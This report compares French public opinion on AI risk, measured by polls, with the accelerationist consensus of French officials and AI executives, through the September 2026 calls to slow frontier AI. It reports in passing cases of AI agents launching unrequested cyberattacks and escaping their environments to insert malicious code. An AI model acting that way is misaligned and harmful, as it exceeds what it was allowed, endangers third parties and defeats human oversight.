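# French public opinion on AI risk compared with the French elite consensus

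## Who is being compared, and how French opinion is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a topic of everyday conversation in France after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Polls since then have usually found both growing use and considerable worry. In June 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'IA est utilisée par deux Français sur trois mais reste une menace* (2026), two in three French people used AI and a majority called it a threat. French governments, meanwhile, have treated AI as something the country has to build, finance and adopt quickly.

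In this report, the elite consensus is the view of most French ministers, official advisers and AI business leaders that France should develop AI fast and that extreme risks are secondary. An opinion gap is a difference between what most respondents say they want and what the government does or says. The comparison is uneven because the evidence on the public comes from polls of a thousand people or more, while the evidence on the elite comes mostly from speeches and official reports.

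### The elite, and the evidence for its views

The elite here means President Emmanuel Macron, the ministers responsible for AI, the official commissions that advise them, the founders of French AI companies, and a handful of prominent researchers. Anne Le Hénanff is the minister for AI and digital affairs. According to a 2026 text from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government wants France to rank among the sovereign powers in AI. The best-known founder is Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, the Paris company behind the chatbot Le Chat. The researchers include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long dismissed extinction scenarios.

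These circles overlap. Mensch and LeCun sat on the government's AI Commission of 2023–24. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026) records Mensch's appearance on 12 May before an inquiry into France's digital dependence. A month later, according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*, he attended a G7 working lunch with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

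Members of parliament are a borderline case in this group. They do not set AI strategy, but their reports on it give some idea of how far agreement reaches across parties. For its 2024 report on generative AI, OPECST, parliament's joint office for assessing science and technology, appointed four rapporteurs from four political tendencies. The three who were still in parliament at the end, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, came from the far-right National Rally, the conservative Republicans and the Socialists, and they signed the same 18 recommendations. In the Senate, Michallet and Garnier, in *L'entreprise « 5.0 »*, describe AI as above all a matter of competitiveness for every company. Because their subject was companies, that statement is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks.

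French officials also pay attention to AI's harms. The government's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, CIANum, has published a long report on how generative AI affects users' autonomy and mental health, especially among minors. Open dissent on the larger dangers is rarer. Poussart (2026), in *Il y a un risque existentiel pour notre civilisation et notre démocratie*, reports a television debate in which David Cormand, a Green member of the European Parliament, used the words of the title, which mean "There is an existential risk to our civilisation and our democracy."

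No pollster appears to have published a survey that asks French members of parliament about AI policy or extreme risks. The closest substitute is a questionnaire about AI office tools, which the Assembly's quaestors, the deputies who run its administration, sent to all deputies and their staff, some 2,600 people, in March 2026. Bonnet and Masséglia (2026), the two deputies who wrote up the results, received 425 usable replies. Of the 250 people who answered a question about what calls for vigilance with these tools, 43.6% mentioned confidentiality, 36% the reliability of the answers, and 14% dependence or the loss of critical thinking. A few respondents asked in free comments for a guarantee against job cuts. The list of themes does not include loss of control, which is unsurprising because the survey was about tasks such as rewording emails and summarising documents. The figures also combine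 deputies' answers with those of their assistants, so they do not show what the deputies alone think.

Business leaders have answered more surveys, again mostly about their own firms. The public investment bank Bpifrance surveyed 1,209 heads of small and mid-sized companies for a study published in June 2025, and weighted the answers by company size and sector, according to its *L'IA une révolution technologique pour les PME*. ActuIA's *AI in French SMEs and mid-sized companies* reports that 58% of them saw AI as a matter of survival within three to five years, but only 43% had an AI strategy. OpinionWay's *Gestion des risques des PME et ETI 2024* (2025), sponsored by the insurer QBE, surveyed 300 executives and risk managers. Only 58 of their firms had adopted AI, and about half of those named cybersecurity as a risk. An executive who worries about the company's cybersecurity may have no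 view on whether AI endangers society.

Britain has some of the data on elite opinion about AI that France lacks. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov carried out, found that 44% of British MPs felt optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. In May 2026 the consultancy Teneo compared the British public, politicians and technology professionals, and concluded in *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) that the professionals were poor judges of what worried the other two groups. Chiappetta (2023) studied the attitudes of members of the European Parliament's special committee on AI in *Navigating the AI frontier*. None of these findings can safely be applied to France.

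The French elite consensus is therefore an inference from public statements. Ministers speak to investors and foreign governments as well as to voters, so some may privately fear a loss of control but think it unwise to say so. This evidence cannot distinguish them from ministers who have no such fear.

### Pollsters and samples

Seven polling firms recur in the French figures. Ifop, the oldest, dates from 1938. Ipsos bva has been the French business of Ipsos since Ipsos bought its rival BVA. OpinionWay, Elabe and Toluna Harris Interactive poll regularly for the media and for companies, YouGov is British, and Cluster17 is a newcomer that grew out of academic work on political values. A sponsor normally pays for a survey and helps to choose its subject, and the titles of two studies suggest that their sponsors had different interests. Google and the consultancy Euralia paid Toluna Harris Interactive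 for *Les enjeux du numérique et du développement de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Gérard, Reich and Riedler, 2025). The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, paid OpinionWay for the survey behind *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* ("Only 8% of the French want to accelerate AI").

French pollsters usually work with quota samples, recruiting respondents until the sample matches the census shares for sex, age, occupation and region. Ifop's *Les Français et les IA génératives* (2025), a survey for the consulting firm Talan, is a typical example. 1,100 adults filled in an online questionnaire on 18 and 19 March 2025, with quotas for sex, age and occupation within each region and size of town. Cluster17's *Regard des Français sur le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), a survey of 2,242 people for the magazine Le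 Point, used almost the same criteria. Cluster17 also sorts respondents by their values. One group in its *Le regard des Français sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the mostly young and highly educated "Multiculturalists", makes up 7% of the population.

In a random sample, the pollster selects people or addresses by chance, so nobody can volunteer. Verian (2026) polled the British about AI this way, using a panel open only to residents of addresses drawn from the Royal Mail's master file, and notes that such panels are relatively expensive to build. A quota sample can match the country on every trait the pollster chose and still differ from it on another. For AI polls, the most obvious such trait is ease with computers, which is presumably greater among people who join online panels. AI use also varies enormously. Among Ifop's respondents who had heard of generative AI, 85% of those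 aged 18 to 24 used it, against 19% of those aged 65 and over. Online polls may therefore overstate how many French people use AI. It is harder to guess whether they overstate or understate worry, and the usual margin of error, about three points for a sample of 1,000, covers only random error.

### Questions, and how much the answers weigh

A prompted question names the danger or the policy and offers set answers. Odoxa's *Baromètre de l'économie* (2026) asked people whether they saw innovation, robotisation and AI as an opportunity or a threat, "something that frightens you". For AI, 59% chose threat and 40% opportunity. For innovation in general, 84% chose opportunity, so respondents were not simply hostile to anything new. The question offered no middle answer. Someone who finds AI useful for writing letters but alarming for the labour market had to choose one answer or decline, and only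 1% declined.

Prompted questions also collect answers from people who know almost nothing about the subject. In Ifop's survey, 14% of respondents had never heard of generative AI. Ifop gave them a one-sentence definition and later asked them, like everyone else, whether its emergence worried them. This group made up 13% of those who said it did. Their worry may be sincere, but they had first heard of generative AI only a few minutes earlier.

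An open question lets respondents answer in their own words. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the organisers ran an online consultation that asked one, and the question became the title of the report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). The consultation gave participants no list of dangers, but they were volunteers, there were no quotas to make them resemble the country, and the question steered them towards proposals and away from fears. French evidence thus tends to come either from good samples given a leading list of answers or from self-selected participants asked a freer question.

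Salience is how much an issue matters to people relative to other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. Pollsters measure it by asking people to rank their concerns or name the most important one. The Assembly's questionnaire gives a small example of a common concern with low salience. Confidentiality was the top concern, yet Bonnet and Masséglia observe that users do not always put it first when they pick a tool. Of those who described their use, 63% relied on the American ChatGPT, against 18% for Mistral's Le Chat. One person whom the Assembly's digital team interviewed called the rule about confidential information "theory" and said that efficiency took priority once work had started. Similarly, voters can sincerely worry about the dangers of AI without thinking of them when they vote.

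### Three families of danger

"Worry about AI" covers at least three kinds of danger. The first is everyday harms that people can already experience, namely false information, fraud, loss of privacy, and the effects on children and mental health that fill the CIANum report. The second is job losses, which have their own polls. *L'intelligence artificielle dans le monde du travail* (Lévy, Reich and Ollivier, 2023) described the French as divided but mostly hostile on that subject. The third is extreme risks, which include AI-assisted weapons and large cyberattacks; loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system; and existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Some concerns fit none of these categories, such as data centres' use of electricity and water and France's dependence on American suppliers.

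The families matter because a single figure or word can cover more than one of them. Teneo reports that safety has overtaken jobs as the main British worry, but it counts both fraud and loss of control as safety, and a person afraid of a cloned voice on the telephone wants a different law from a person afraid of extinction. Cormand used "existential risk" to mean a risk to civilisation and democracy, in a debate largely about abuses of AI and the power of American and Chinese technology companies. The poll in Loupia (2026), *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*, falls entirely within the third family. The British firm Public First asked about the destruction of humanity for the news outlet Politico, and 62.3% of the French respondents saw at least a moderate risk of it. Because the question was prompted, the poll does not measure how many of them would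 have raised the subject themselves.

### From ChatGPT to the calls for a slowdown

Generative AI spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared. Ifop put its use at 16% of French adults in May 2023 and 39% in March 2025. In March 2024, the state's AI Commission, led by the economist Philippe Aghion and the business leader Anne Bouverot, delivered *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, the main statement of the case for building first. At their parliamentary hearing on 26 March, Senator Christine Lavarde began with ChatGPT's effect on public awareness (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024).

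The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, came into force in August 2024 and applies in France. A later package, the Digital Omnibus, delays and simplifies parts of it. On 10 and 11 February 2025, Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and companies. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, with the leaders' summit at Evian in June. Days before Mensch's lunch there, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its most capable models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide. CIANum responded with a note on Europe's dependence, *Dependance Day ?*, at a time when the argument for French models looked unusually strong.

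Three months later, the heads of the American laboratories themselves asked for a slower pace. On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Elon Musk endorsed the essay within about an hour, Altman by early afternoon and Hassabis in the evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, answered that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and Amodei accepted that democracies could slow only by as much as their lead over China allowed.

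Puel (2026) translated the full text of Amodei's call to slow AI development for the review Le Grand Continent the day it came out, under the title *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. Puel pointed out that Amodei had changed his mind. In January he had called AI an existential risk but still thought slowing it down was essentially impossible. In November he followed up with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

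In September, Amodei asked for pacing, which he wrote "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A pause is a temporary halt to the development of the most advanced models, so a French respondent who tells a pollster that development should pause is asking for more than Amodei did.

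## The government's case: build French AI first

The government and the French Artificial Intelligence Commission both believe that France has hardly started building AI, so a pause makes little sense to them. In the English edition of its report, *AI* (2024), the Commission argued that France had to rise to the challenge "or risk losing control of our future". It meant France's control over its own economy and institutions, not people's control over machines. A minister and a worried citizen can therefore both want to keep control of AI but support opposite policies.

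### Falling behind and depending on others

The AI Commission's evidence that France was behind was mostly about money and market share. Investment in AI was 20 times higher in the United States than in France, and three or four times higher relative to the size of each economy. One American company had 80% of the market for designing the graphics processors that AI models run on, and three American companies had two-thirds of the world market for data centres. Three of the twelve companies in a Stanford ranking of the most accurate models were European, two French and one German.

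The members thought this had happened before. Between 2001 and 2022, wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States and by 14% in France. They attributed almost all of the growth gap between 1997 and 2006 to sectors that made digital technology or used it heavily. They also cited the earlier example of China, where the Ming and Qing dynasties turned against foreign trade and new technology. In the mid-seventeenth century, Chinese output per head was 10% to 20% below that of Britain or France. By 1900 it was a tenth of theirs, and foreign powers were imposing treaties on China.

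The Chinese example proves less than the Commission wanted. The emperors closed a whole economy for generations and moved people away from the southern coast. Nobody in the French debate proposes anything like that, and a temporary halt to the largest models would still let French companies use every existing model. The American comparison is more relevant, because France lost ground in digital technology without ever banning it.

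The AI Commission saw dependence as a danger in itself. A country that only uses foreign systems has little say over the values built into them, and its government has little leverage over the companies that run them. The Commission wanted France to use good systems from anywhere while building a European alternative, and to aim for superiority in a few parts of the industry rather than chase the leaders in all of them. It rejected self-sufficiency as an illusion. The danger of dependence was still fairly abstract in 2024, but it became concrete in June 2026 with the American order against Anthropic.

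The Commission listed bureaucracy, a lack of public engagement with technology, and "our collective aversion to risk" among the causes of French weakness. If caution is one reason France fell behind, then a poll that shows a cautious public is evidence of the problem, and a government that holds this view will try to change the public's mind before it changes its policy. The Commission's first recommendation was to help people make AI their own, with continuing public debates and "AI cafés". It also warned that AI could face mass rejection unless the technology gave citizens and workers more power.

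### Growth, public services and jobs

The growth forecast is based on two historical comparisons. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to growth if it raised productivity as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it raised it only as much as digital technology did in the United States around 2000. After ten years, French GDP would be between €250 billion and €420 billion higher, roughly the output of all French industry.

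In summary, the Commission said that AI could double France's growth. It put growth without AI at 1.35% a year, so only the comparison with electricity supports that claim. The comparison with digital technology gives an increase of about 60%. The boost would also be temporary, ending once every company had adopted AI. A permanent boost would require AI to speed up the discovery of new ideas, which the members thought possible but could not quantify. AI speeding up research on AI itself is one of the effects that led Amodei to call for a slowdown.

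The examples from public services are more modest. Since September 2023, the education authority in Lyon has used an AI tool called Cassandre to help 40 human-resources managers answer questions from 45,183 teachers about postings and transfers. Sweden's public employment service used AI to recommend vacancies, which raised the rate at which people found work by about 0.6%. The Commission calculated that the same increase in France would mean just over 12,000 more hires, though it admitted that the Swedish result was hard to apply to France. These gains are useful, but none of them requires French models or the world's most advanced ones.

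The AI Commission was reassuring about employment. It found that 19 jobs out of 20 include tasks that AI cannot perform, so AI could directly replace only about 5% of jobs in a country like France. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also makes companies more productive, which lowers prices, raises demand and leads to hiring. The Commission's own analysis suggested that employment rose in companies that adopted AI. The Commission accepted that some sectors could lose jobs overall, and noted that translators and voice artists were already losing work.

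A company that adopts AI may grow by taking customers from one that does not, so more jobs in the adopting companies do not show that the country gains jobs overall. The 5% figure also depends on what AI could do in early 2024. Elsewhere in the document, the members expected AI to learn to reason, do mathematics and assist people in every task by the end of the decade. If they were right, the share of jobs that include tasks AI cannot do should shrink.

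The Commission also ran a consultation through a government app, which drew 6,917 responses. Most participants did not fear that their own jobs would disappear or lose value, although women and blue-collar workers were more worried than others. More men than women took part, and the Commission said that the participants did not fully represent the population. The participants' clearest request was for training, which was also one of the Commission's main proposals.

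The whole plan would have cost the state €5 billion a year for five years, or 0.3% of public spending.

### What the official texts make of extreme risk

The Commission devoted a chapter to the question "Should we be afraid of AI?" and answered no, but said people should be vigilant, as with any tool. It said no system could yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, "let alone" threaten the species. It considered such prospects hypothetical and said they might never materialise, so they could not be "the alpha and omega" of policy. But it said they did call for vigilance, and that France needed the means to evaluate the most advanced systems and anticipate new risks.

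Much of this argument is about timing. It rebuts the claim that the AI of 2024 could wipe out humanity, which hardly anybody believed. The researchers who signed warnings in 2023 were mostly afraid of later systems. The Commission was less dismissive of the risks from those systems than its summary suggests. In a chapter on whether to prepare for AI that is smarter than people, it answered yes, and it expected machines to overtake humans gradually in more and more areas. That expectation matters because it implies that governments will have time to react, but the chapter offers little evidence that progress will be gradual.

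The members also compared fears of AI with older fears about trains and electricity. Some people had wrongly believed that the speed of trains would blind passengers, while others worried about accidents, which did happen and led to regulation. The comparison is fair for most everyday harms but works less well for extinction, because societies survived railway accidents and learned from them how to make railways safe.

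The Commission was careless with the warnings. It described a declaration that put the risk of extinction on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, but its footnote cites a different text, the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. The statement on extinction came out two months later and did not call for a pause, so one can accept either text and reject the other.

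The Commission's confidence about weapons and cyberattacks has not held up well. It saw no sign that generative AI made chemical or biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did, and cited a single exercise by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It also doubted that AI would permanently change the balance between cybercriminals and defenders, as long as defenders used AI too. In May 2026, CeSIA reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 271 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Anthropic was working with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, so defenders were using AI as the Commission had hoped, but Anthropic also considered the model too dangerous to release.

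The authors knew that the public felt differently. They cited an Ipsos survey for the insurer AXA, from May and June 2023, in which 68% of the French wanted a pause in the development of AI, as did 74% of Americans and 79% of Chinese. They also cited a later Ipsos survey in which 77% of the French called AI a real revolution, and concluded from the two that people are both fascinated by AI and afraid of it. They did not take the 68% as a reason to pause, or explain why a pause would be wrong.

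Parliamentarians used similar language. In the summary of their 2024 report, Sabatou and colleagues wrote that AI feeds both irrational anxieties and excessive expectations. At a later hearing of the science office, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the opening speaker said that advances in AI could be dizzying, then listed the fears that came up most, which were about jobs, the environment and copyright, not extreme risks. Mensch has been blunter. He told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, was about "creating God", and that as an atheist he did not believe in it.

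The claim that extreme risks distract from present harms is therefore only partly about priorities. The Commission listed present harms at length, including stereotypes, leaks of confidential information, disinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies. But a government can work on these harms and on extreme risks at once unless they compete for the same staff and money, which the Commission did not try to show.

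### The Paris summit

On 10 February 2025, at the end of the first day of the AI Action Summit, Macron pitched this case to investors and entrepreneurs in the Grand Palais (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, official transcript). In a short speech, he used "accelerate" or a related word about a dozen times and never mentioned risk or safety. He said France wanted to speed up and close the gap. It had plenty of low-carbon nuclear electricity, he said, so companies could "plug, baby, plug" where his American friend had to drill. He also said France would build data centres as fast as it had rebuilt Notre-Dame.

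According to the transcript of his speech, Macron said that Europe had to "synchronize" with the rest of the world, though the press often quoted him as saying "resynchronise". He was speaking more narrowly than the quotation suggests, about authorisations, clinical trials and slow procedures in many sectors. He promised to use the Notre-Dame method for data centres and for permission to bring AI to market. He did not say in the speech that Europe should copy American rules on dangerous models. He also promised to protect copyright and children, and left regulation for the next day's talks with heads of state and government.

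On 11 February, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *REPLAY*, Macron named rapid acceleration, trust and international governance as the summit's three messages. Stieffatre reported for Agence Europe that he wanted a "framework of trust" that would protect privacy and creativity and prevent the use of AI for mass control. These are real concerns about what people do with AI, but none of them is about a system that its makers can no longer direct.

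People remembered the figure of €109 billion, the private investment in France promised by French and foreign companies. Macron called this the right scale compared with recent American announcements. The obvious comparison, which the record of a foreign affairs committee meeting at the Assemblée nationale mentions, is Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to spend about $500 billion over four years. The two amounts are similar per person, at about €1,600 in France and roughly $1,500 in the United States. France would compare much less well with all American spending on AI, since Stargate was only one project. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced another €200 billion for the whole EU and said that global leadership was "still up for grabs".

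Public spending was much smaller. Four days before the summit, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, a committee of ministers, had adopted a plan to make France an AI power. *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) put investment in research and technology since 2018 at a little over €2.5 billion. It also described France as already a champion of AI, which fits poorly with the AI Commission's talk of decline but suits a document meant partly for investors. A later report on the national strategy, published by Vie publique, put the state's investment in the phase from 2023 to 2025 at €1.1 billion. The report criticised the government for launching that phase without a prior evaluation and then changing its priorities, budget and timetable. The phase began before the Commission reported, but €1.1 billion over three years is still far below the Commission's €5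 billion a year.

*Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* ("Billions for AI... and nothing else"), in the technology newsletter Cafetech, described the summit as officially about AI in the public interest but said it had become a promotion of France. The summit was less successful diplomatically than commercially. Many countries signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the think tank Ifri, called their absence "a slap in the face for French diplomacy", because the Élysée had wanted an alliance of democracies behind the text.

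### Rules that come too early

The usual French objection to strict AI law is that it helps companies that are already dominant. A large American company can hire lawyers and auditors, while a start-up has to pay for them out of the money it needs for research. The AI Commission argued that if the law restricts access to data, innovation may be left to a few players who can collect more of it and bear the cost of regulation. It also feared that excessive intervention would harm innovation. But it blamed France and Europe for regulating digital technology too late, and it wanted a tougher competition policy because the American giants had dominated AI from the start.

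France acted on the objection while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in a paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The following month, Macron warned that Europe could end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Mistral had an interest in the outcome, and its adviser Cédric O, a former digital minister, sat on the AI Commission. France lost most of that argument. The final Act contains binding duties for general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. France and every other member state voted for it in February 2024.

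Macron later focused on simplification. Science Business reported that he made it one of his three priorities for Europe at an AI event in Paris in November 2025. A week earlier, the German chancellor Friedrich Merz had called for "radical simplification" at a joint summit in Berlin. According to CeSIA, France also backed the Digital Omnibus, a simplification package that delays the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by almost two years.

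France's position in 2023 and its later one concern different dangers. The 2023 paper targeted the rules that now deal with extreme risks. France later supported delaying the duties on high-risk systems, which under the Act are mostly those that the police use or that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. That delay weakens protection against everyday harms, but the Omnibus leaves in place the safety duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. The best evidence that France resisted law on extreme risks is therefore three years old, and its more recent position is hard to reconcile with the claim that present harms should come first.

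The argument that strict rules protect incumbents also has a problem: if it were right, large companies should welcome those rules. Yet *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, who accuses the European Commission of teaming up with the technology industry to deregulate. A defender of the French view could reply that a large company may gain ground on small rivals under strict rules and still prefer rules that cost less to follow. That is plausible, but it supports exempting small companies and does not explain why the largest should also have more time.

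### Safety work under the same government

Mensch and LeCun dismiss AI risk, at least where extinction is concerned, but the government's record is more mixed. The AI Commission, which called extinction hypothetical, also proposed a World AI Organization, in which governments, researchers, companies and trade unions would set binding standards for AI systems and for how to audit them. This proposal suggests that the Commission's members did not see AI as just another tool.

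France had also signed the Bletchley declaration of November 2023, in which governments recognised that the most advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. It nominated an expert to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published just before the Paris summit. The summit's declaration has a different emphasis. In the French text published by the Gendarmerie nationale, the signatories put science first among their guiding principles, alongside practical solutions focused on open AI models.

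In January 2025, days before the summit, the government set up INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. It brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a state team of digital specialists. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it with the economy ministry. This is close to what the AI Commission had requested to anticipate new risks, and the choice of a defence body suggests that officials see AI as more than a commercial opportunity. But INESIA is a network with no legal identity of its own. It can test models and advise ministers, but it cannot keep a model off the market.

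France announced that it would work towards an international consensus on AI safety for its 2026 G7 presidency. CeSIA quoted this priority shortly before digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, and argued that France had a mandate from its voters to pursue it. Because CeSIA wanted France to do more, it is a fairly reliable source when it credits the government with something. But a stated priority is a weak commitment. In the same text, CeSIA complained that the Paris summit had brought no significant progress on coordinating against risks, even though Macron had named international governance as one of his themes there.

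Open dissent within the elite, as defined here, is limited. Cormand and CIANum have been critical, but about harms other than extinction. The disagreement is easier to see within the official texts, which call extinction speculative and then ask for the means to detect it coming. "Dismissive" is too strong a word for that position, but French officials have mostly left extreme risk to experts and diplomats while treating growth as a presidential matter.

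### After the September 2026 calls

Until September 2026, Macron and Mensch could answer calls for a slowdown by pointing out that the leaders of the AI race were not slowing down either. Then Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said they wanted to slow down. Loupia (2026), in *Les patrons de l’IA veulent ralentir la course*, objected that neither Amodei nor his first two supporters had said how a slowdown would work. That is a little harsh on Amodei, who had set out a sequence of steps, though there was not yet an agreement.

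The first major European answer came from Brussels. In her State of the Union address on 16 September, von der Leyen called on Europe to "pace the frontier", in Amodei's phrase. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the EU would bring AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace it. Von der Leyen also promised to work more closely on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (Euronews, 2026).

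Von der Leyen did back a slowdown, as reported. She said that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down on self-improving models, and that Europe should be equally clear. She mentioned AI agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. But she offered only a meeting and cooperation on testing, with no new law and no date. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, told Soares and Jahangir that he found her unusually direct about the risks. He also said that Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for a system that nobody could show to be under human control. By contrast, Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric almost wholesale.

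Von der Leyen also said in the speech that Europe did not have to develop the most advanced technology to get the most value from it, which may matter more for the French case. A year earlier she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence. The AI Commission also wanted Europe to choose carefully where to compete, but it had insisted that a country that only used systems built elsewhere could not control its future. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, made a similar point to Soares and Jahangir, that Europe does not need to win the race to build the largest models but needs enough technical depth to keep its advantages in applying them. The European Commission was still pursuing AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for European companies, and a law meant to triple computing capacity in the EU.

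The French documents and speeches that define the build-first position all predate the September calls, so they do not settle how its supporters would answer Amodei, and their arguments could support different answers. Someone who mainly worries that France is behind could welcome a slowdown by the leading American companies, since it would give Mistral time to catch up. The same person would oppose limits that applied equally to every company and locked in the current ranking. Much would depend on whether the limits were set above or below the level of the best French models. Someone who thinks the extreme risks are speculative would have no safety reason to accept limits at any level, and might suspect the Americans of wanting to protect their lead.

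France would need a place in the negotiations to press any of these points. According to Soares and Jahangir, the laboratories von der Leyen planned to bring together were the leading American ones.

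## The case that the public wants a slower and safer course

CeSIA believes the government should act on the public's caution, which the French AI Commission saw as a weakness that France had to overcome. In spring 2026, CeSIA published results from an OpinionWay survey and argued that opposition to faster AI development was one of the few things that united a polarised country.

### The argument

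Only 8% of OpinionWay's respondents shared Macron's wish to speed up AI development in France and Europe. Respondents preferred AI to be "primarily oriented towards safety, rights and ethics" rather than towards performance and innovation, by 62% to 21%. Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities of AI that threaten human life or fundamental rights. According to CeSIA, large majorities across the political spectrum also supported international red lines, compulsory independent audits, stricter legal liability for AI providers and compulsory reporting of incidents.

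CeSIA concluded that there was a considerable gap between what citizens think and what politicians do. It credited the AI Act as the first binding international law on general-purpose AI. But it argued that delays in applying the Act, and a growing number of deepfakes, automated scams and cases of harm to minors' mental health, showed that people were not yet getting the protection they expected. It also doubted that the European Commission would enforce the law against American AI companies, since the Commission had been slow and lenient in punishing digital platforms.

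The incidents in this argument are all everyday harms. A government could respond to them by enforcing the AI Act strictly, without slowing down the most advanced models. CeSIA also wants action on extreme risks, and cites the answers about bans, weapons and loss of control in support. It wrote that citizens in every G7 country found the current legal framework inadequate, but gave no figures for the other six.

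Organisations that do not campaign on AI safety have noticed a similar gap. YouGov summed up the mood of the Paris summit as "regulation out, investment in" and contrasted it with public opinion in seven EU countries. IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 3,010 adults in ten European countries, including France. Only 22% chose competitiveness as Europe's top technological goal, while 42% chose safety and resilience and 36% chose inclusion. These figures cover all ten countries, and the French sample was probably only about 300 people.

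*Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a milder version of the gap, based on a survey in nine countries. Dessewffy argues that people use AI, see its benefits and want rules rather than bans, while their institutions have yet to act. If he is right, the public wants safer AI but not necessarily slower development.

### How many want to slow down

In the OpinionWay survey, 42% wanted to slow AI development strongly or pause it temporarily. This was five times the share who wanted to accelerate it, but not a majority. The remaining half of the sample gave neither answer, and CeSIA's article does not report what they chose. It also omits the sample size, the interview dates and the results by party.

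The missing half's answers could change what the result means. If most of them wanted to keep the current pace, then a majority of the French were content with that pace or wanted to go faster. Someone who approved of the €109 billion announced in Paris could have chosen the current pace, since the investment was already on its way. But the word "strongly" suggests that OpinionWay may also have offered a milder slowdown. If a little over eight of the missing fifty points went to that option, a majority wanted AI to slow down. The published figures fit both readings, but they show that very few people wanted AI to move faster than they thought it already was.

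Public First asked more directly about a pause when it polled 2,094 French adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The fullest French account is Levy (2026), *IA avancée : 62,3 % des Français voient un risque existentiel*. In the poll, 48.3% wanted to suspend development of the most advanced models, 33.4% preferred to continue in order to get the benefits, and 18.3% chose neither. The 15-point lead is much too large to be due to sampling error, but supporters of a halt again fall just short of half.

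In Public First's poll, 48% backed a pause, while in OpinionWay's only 42% backed either a pause or a strong slowdown. One likely reason is that Public First asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, which left those who wanted a modest slowdown without an obvious answer. Recent news may also have influenced responses. Amodei had published his call for a slowdown the day before the interviews began, and on 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that AI development was out of control.

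Both figures are well below the 68% who wanted a pause in the 2023 Ipsos survey for AXA. The questions differed, so support has not necessarily fallen. But anyone who claims majority support for a pause today has to rely on the oldest of the three surveys.

The evidence is stronger on regulation. In autumn 2025, YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain to choose between two statements, whose wording appears in its German results (YouGov 2025). One prioritised effective government regulation, "even if this slows down the development of AI". The other prioritised the free development of new technology, even if that left the industry less regulated. In Germany, 59% chose regulation, 19% chose free development and 22% did not know.

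Across the seven countries, between 55% and 73% chose regulation and between 11% and 20% chose free development. Euronews (2025) reports that the 73% was in Spain. YouGov's summary does not give a separate French figure on this question, but the ranges imply that at least 55% of the French put regulation first and at most 20% put free development first. The interviews probably took place in late September 2025, since YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025) gives 23 September to 1 October for the Romanian part of the study, which had 1,033 respondents.

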